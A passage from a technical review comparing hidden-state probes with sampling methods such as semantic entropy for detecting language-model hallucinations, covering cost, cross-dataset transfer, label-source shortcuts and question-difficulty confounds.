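| Probe with a second model as verifier | 0 or 1 | one pass of the verifier |
| EigenScore | 200 | eigenvalues |
| SelfCheckGPT | 200 | 10 contradiction checks |
| P(True) with samples shown | 201 | none |
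| Semantic entropy | 200 | 18 to 90 entailment checks |

For ten sampled answers, semantic entropy needs 18 entailment checks if they all agree (nine comparisons, each in two directions) and up to 90 if they all differ. Generating the answers in parallel can keep the delay below ten times that of a single answer, but the total computation still grows with the number of samples. Probes can also require extra computation to find the exact answer token. Orgad and colleagues sometimes prompted a language model up to five times to extract it.

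Measured times also suggest that probes are faster than sampling. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report about 10 milliseconds per prompt for extracting hidden states and 111 milliseconds for running SAPLMA, once the model had loaded. EigenScore took about six hours per dataset on a 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly 43 seconds per answer for a set of 500. In Aiersilan's experiments on a small graphics card, the sampling methods took up most of the four to eight hours of computing. The biography test needed 18 new answers for every claim, so its 150 claims required 2,700.

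For a service that checks every answer, this difference could be reason enough to choose a probe over sampling, and it is why Kossen and colleagues developed semantic entropy probes. For occasional questions where an error would have serious consequences, ten extra answers may be worth generating.

### What sampling avoids

Sampling doesn't train on labels, so it can't learn a label source's mistakes, and researchers can apply it to a new kind of question without collecting labels first. The discrete version of semantic entropy also works on models whose hidden states and token probabilities are private.

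Labels can still influence the design of a sampling-based detector. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for grouping short answers partly because it led to good detection. For the biographies, they switched to a smaller entailment model that gave a higher AUROC on training data, and relaxed the rule for when two answers match. They also set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of GPT-4's answers contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown", which treats refusals as a sign of error. A few such choices leave far less room for overfitting than the thousands of weights in a probe.

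### Comparisons from 2026

Recent studies have not settled whether probes or sampling methods detect hallucinations better, because few test both on freely generated answers with labels checked by people. In Aiersilan's study, sampling methods perform at chance because of how paired benchmarks are structured. Obeso and colleagues' probes outperform an adapted form of semantic entropy on long answers.

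*BEACON* reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and at most 0.58 for its versions of SelfCheckGPT. Its own detector, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other features, reached 0.82 in its best run. Several of these features, such as consistency between chains of reasoning and stability across rephrasings of the question, also require the model to answer more than once. The gain therefore shows that combining signals can help, but it provides little evidence about hidden states.

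The study by Hussain and Kantarcioglu is the closest match, but the doubts about its RAGTruth and HaluBench results also apply to this comparison. On HaluBench, the two best probes scored far above the methods that don't use labels. If the tested model did not write the answers, its own samples could show how uncertain it was about a question but not whether the given answer was wrong, whereas the probes used hidden states computed from that answer and were trained on labels of the same kind.

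## Whether probes carry over to new data and new labels

Researchers test whether a probe carries over to new data by training it on one dataset and measuring its AUROC on another. A probe that detects wrong answers should keep working when the topic, dataset or label source changes, but one that flags long answers because its label source tended to mark them as hallucinated should fail once length no longer predicts the label.

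A failure can have other causes, because a new dataset usually changes several things at once. A probe trained on RAGTruth learns to flag claims that a document doesn't support. It could apply that criterion perfectly to trivia answers and still score badly if they are labelled for factual correctness. A language model may also represent errors in arithmetic and errors about history differently, in which case a probe would not transfer between them even with flawless labels. Success can also be misleading. If ROUGE-L supplies the labels for both datasets, a probe may do well on each just by flagging long answers.

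### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers and tested them on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. They used logistic regression, SAPLMA, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and a classifier on the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. The team also tested ReDeEP, which has settings to tune.

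| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD, trained on RAGTruth | SQuAD, trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | not reported |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last column shows that hidden states help predict the SQuAD labels, so a lack of signal doesn't explain the near-chance results in the middle column. ReDeEP is an exception, scoring 0.52 in both columns. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.50.

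Part of the drop occurs because a probe can score well on RAGTruth by flagging every data-to-text answer, and SQuAD has no data-to-text task. This shortcut also works on Llama 2 13B's answers, where it scores 0.81, compared with 0.80 for SAPLMA and 0.82 for ReDeEP. But logistic regression also beat chance within single RAGTruth tasks, where the shortcut is unavailable, and it lost that advantage on SQuAD too.

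The labels changed along with the data. People marked unsupported spans in RAGTruth, while for SQuAD a Llama-3 70B judge compared each answer with a reference. We therefore can't attribute the drop to the hidden states alone.

The way Dubanowska and colleagues calculated AUROC may also have affected the result. Their figures for single tasks seem to come from yes-or-no predictions, and if the figures here do too, they depend on the cut-off. A new kind of prompt can raise all of a probe's scores together. For example, a probe that gives every right answer 0.80 and every wrong one 0.95 ranks them perfectly, but a cut-off of 0.5 flags them all, and an AUROC calculated from those flags is 0.5. The logistic-regression probe had an F1 score of only 0.33 on SQuAD, which suggests that it gave most answers the same label. It might still have kept some of its ability to rank answers.

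A second experiment kept the annotators, the criterion and the answering model fixed and changed only the task. Logistic-regression probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored 0.45 to 0.56, averaging 0.52. When tested on the task they were trained on, using the same layer, they averaged 0.58. Transfer failed, but the probes had learned very little that could transfer.

ReDeEP's settings transferred in only one direction. With Llama-3-8B, settings tuned on RAGTruth scored 0.50 on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied documents, compared with 0.62 for settings tuned on Dolly. On RAGTruth, settings tuned on Dolly scored 0.72, compared with 0.75 for settings tuned on RAGTruth. This small loss is weak evidence of robustness, because flagging data-to-text answers, which needs no settings, scores about the same.

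Dubanowska and colleagues recommend testing every detector on a second dataset and checking that a probe's outputs are logically consistent. They cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who negated SAPLMA's test sentences and found that its accuracy fell to chance. Negating a sentence reverses its truth value without changing its topic, so this failure is easier to interpret than one on a new dataset. SAPLMA may have learned to recognise sentences that are true and contain no negation.

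### Ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROCs they reported were above 0.5, but each was the larger of the measured AUROC and 1 minus that value, so a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.30, was reported as 0.70. Even random scores would usually come out slightly above 0.5 under this rule. Someone using a probe on unlabelled data would not know when to reverse it.

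Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUROC of a simple baseline, the model's lowest score for any token of the exact answer, from the AUROC of the transferred probes. The probes rarely beat this baseline, even though the researchers had chosen the layer and token that worked best on each test dataset. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model's confidence in its words, which can be measured without a probe.

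Probes did transfer among tasks that need similar skills, both within a group made up of TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles and within a group of common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several separate representations of truthfulness, one per skill. But similar tasks also tend to have similar answers and labelling rules, and most of these datasets used the same string rule. The probes that Tan and colleagues moved between TriviaQA and SciQ lost 0.02 to 0.06, and their labels also came from a single method. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy probes, whose training labels do not involve correctness, carried over better than ordinary probes.

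### A shift in the average hidden state

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how simple a probe can be. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three supplied-answer datasets: TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, which also contains dialogue. Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and μ₀ that of the correct ones. The mean shift is

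δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Logistic regression on the full hidden state, with a strong penalty on large weights, reached 0.952. Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate detectors, each designed to test one idea, such as tracking how hidden states change from layer to layer. Eleven of them scored 0.68 to 0.89. The twelfth aligns the hidden states of two datasets, so it has no score on a single one. They also ran the original code of a published detector that combines layers, which reached 0.928. None of these detectors scored higher than logistic regression on these datasets.

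Logistic regression can beat δ because it also uses directions in which the two averages are equal. Suppose one number in the hidden state is a little higher for hallucinated answers but also varies with the topic, and a second number varies only with the topic, and in the same way. Subtracting the second from the first removes the effect of topic. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that corrects for such correlations, reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap.

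Lee and colleagues also emphasize that detection fell to 0.499 when they removed δ from the hidden states. For logistic regression, this must happen whatever the labels mean, even if they only mark answers as long or short. If all the weights *w* are zero, every answer gets the same probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is proportional to the difference between the two averages. Removing δ makes the averages equal, so the slope is zero. The loss has no lower minimum, so zero weights are the best fit.

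Nor does a shift reveal its own cause. Any systematic difference between the two groups of answers can move the average hidden state, including who wrote them. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong replies and people wrote the right ones. Lee and colleagues offer five arguments that the shift reflects hallucination:

| Argument | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Length alone scores at most 0.61, and correcting for it barely changes the probe | Word choice, tone and level of detail |
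| Random labels give chance results | Only overfitting is ruled out |
| Three models show the same pattern | All three read the same texts |
| Removing δ ends detection | This holds for any labels |
| Moving hidden states along δ changes how often Qwen picks truthful answers | The choices come from TruthfulQA, where δ was measured |

The last argument is the strongest because it includes a comparison with ten random directions. It shows that δ affects which answers the model chooses on TruthfulQA, but the answer options differ in wording in the same ways as the answers used to find δ.

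Probes trained on different datasets learn directions that have little in common. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.12, where identical directions would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.01. For two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, it was 0.85. Lee and colleagues conclude that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. The probes learning a shortcut would explain these similarities equally well, since a difference in how TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers are written would appear in both halves but not in HaluEval. Even after being adjusted with 500 examples from the new dataset, Mistral-7B's probes averaged only 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on that dataset.

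In a small trial, Lee and colleagues kept the TruthfulQA questions but had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write the answers. The direction derived from the supplied answers scored 0.477 on these 817 answers, whereas δ alone had scored 0.815 on supplied answers for the base version of the same model. Topic and difficulty don't explain the drop, since the questions were the same. It comes from using the model's own answers or from the new labels those answers needed. Lee and colleagues accept that their findings do not extend to free generation.

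### Detecting difficult questions

A probe can also succeed by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. This would be useful in practice but would not mean that the probe detects errors in answers.

Orgad and colleagues' results for different tokens indicate roughly how large this effect is. On TriviaQA, probes at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, achieved 74% of the final probe's lead over chance for Mistral and 82% for Llama. On mathematics problems, the share was about half.

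Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied such question-only probes in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Lee and colleagues, they used the difference between two average hidden states, but measured it at the last token of the question and took the labels from the models' own answers. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a separate company's embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the answering model.

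On TriviaQA, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so predicting which trivia questions a model will get wrong evidently doesn't require access to the model. But on three new datasets, the probe trained on TriviaQA beat the best baseline, by 5 to 18 AUROC points on questions about which country a city is in, by 10 to 22 on people's birth years, and by 4 to 15 on Olympic medals. It did not carry over to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and more training data did not help.

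This is some of the best evidence of transfer for any probe. The probe probably transfers because the hidden state at the end of a question reflects how familiar the model is with the question's subject, and familiarity matters for cities and athletes alike. Consistent with this, models that answered "I don't know" without being told to tended to do so on questions with low probe scores. An earlier study, *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024), used familiarity itself as the label, counting a question as known if every sampled answer was right and unknown if every one was wrong.

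Question-only probes also work when a program supplies the labels. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used unit tests to label a model's code as correct or incorrect. A probe on the last prompt token predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length. Because no judge graded the code, a judge's bias toward short answers or familiar phrasing can't explain this result.

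To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, a test has to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Any signal that depends only on the question then scores exactly 0.5. Kirin (2026) made this comparison on logic puzzles in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A truth-table program supplied the labels, and the probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before any answer appeared.

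Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on 1,164 further questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. When comparing two answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. This estimate comes from only 73 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 84%, which is still above chance. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so the text itself contains much of this signal.

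Kirin also found that some of the GSM8K labels reflected a solution's length more than its correctness. With a limit of 224 tokens per answer, 61% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94% of the answers that the program could read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would mostly learn which solutions run long.

### Recall and truth

A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or despite knowing it. Simhi and colleagues (2024) separate these cases and, according to Orgad and colleagues, use repeated samples to assess what a model knows. A probe that recognises unfamiliar questions could catch the first kind of error and miss the second. Orgad and colleagues also had a probe choose among 30 samples, and their results suggest that probes have some ability to detect the second kind.

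Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. In their example, many texts mention Barack Obama with Chicago. A model may use this association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly.

The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences to finish, based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They labeled the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. About one error in six was associated. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers.

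| Detector, Llama-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Predicting unassociated errors from the subject's Wikipedia page views, without a language model, scores within 0.06 of the best probe. Much of what probes detect in these errors could therefore be the subject's obscurity. Associated errors occur mainly with popular subjects, where they make up 29% of errors, compared with 1% for the least popular.

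The two groups differ partly by definition. Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers in one internal measurement, so some similarity in the hidden states is to be expected. They acknowledge this in the case of attention and report that disturbing other parts of the computation gave the same pattern.

Wrong labels could also contribute. If the label source marks a true answer as wrong, that answer will still depend on the subject as other correct answers do, so it will often be counted among the associated errors. The effect is probably small. If the source mislabeled 5% of the true answers this way and half of those exceeded the threshold, they would make up about 7% of the associated errors, and a perfect detector would still score 0.97.

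The 0.69 is still above chance, and it comes from the model's last layer, which is rarely the best one for probes. The results support the claim that probes mostly detect failed recall, but they don't rule out a weaker signal of truth.

### One set of answers, two label sources

None of these tests isolates the effect of the label source. The cleanest test would keep the answers and hidden states fixed and change only the labels. Researchers would label the same answers using two sources, train one probe on each set of labels, and score both probes against both sets on held-out questions. One of the sources should be human annotators.

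In the constructed example, where the label source marked every long answer as hallucinated, the probe that copied those labels scored highest when tested against them, while the perfect detector scored highest when tested against the truth. Independent label errors would not change the ranking, so a clear change in which probe scores highest means that at least one probe has learned something specific to its label source.

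Several of the studies described earlier include parts of this design. Santilli and colleagues come closest, but they did not score their two probes against human labels. Srey and colleagues compared two sets of training labels but used only one set of test labels. The trained detectors that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ took text as input instead of hidden states.

A fuller test would need little new annotation. The 900 answers in the audit by Valjakka and colleagues already have labels from a person, seven judges and ROUGE-L. Open models generated the answers, so researchers with access to the texts could recompute the hidden states. They could then train probes on other questions, some with a judge's labels and some with ROUGE-L's, and score them against each set of labels for the 900 answers. With 300 answers per model, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.03,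 so the test would clearly show a gap as large as those in the constructed example but could miss one of 0.02.
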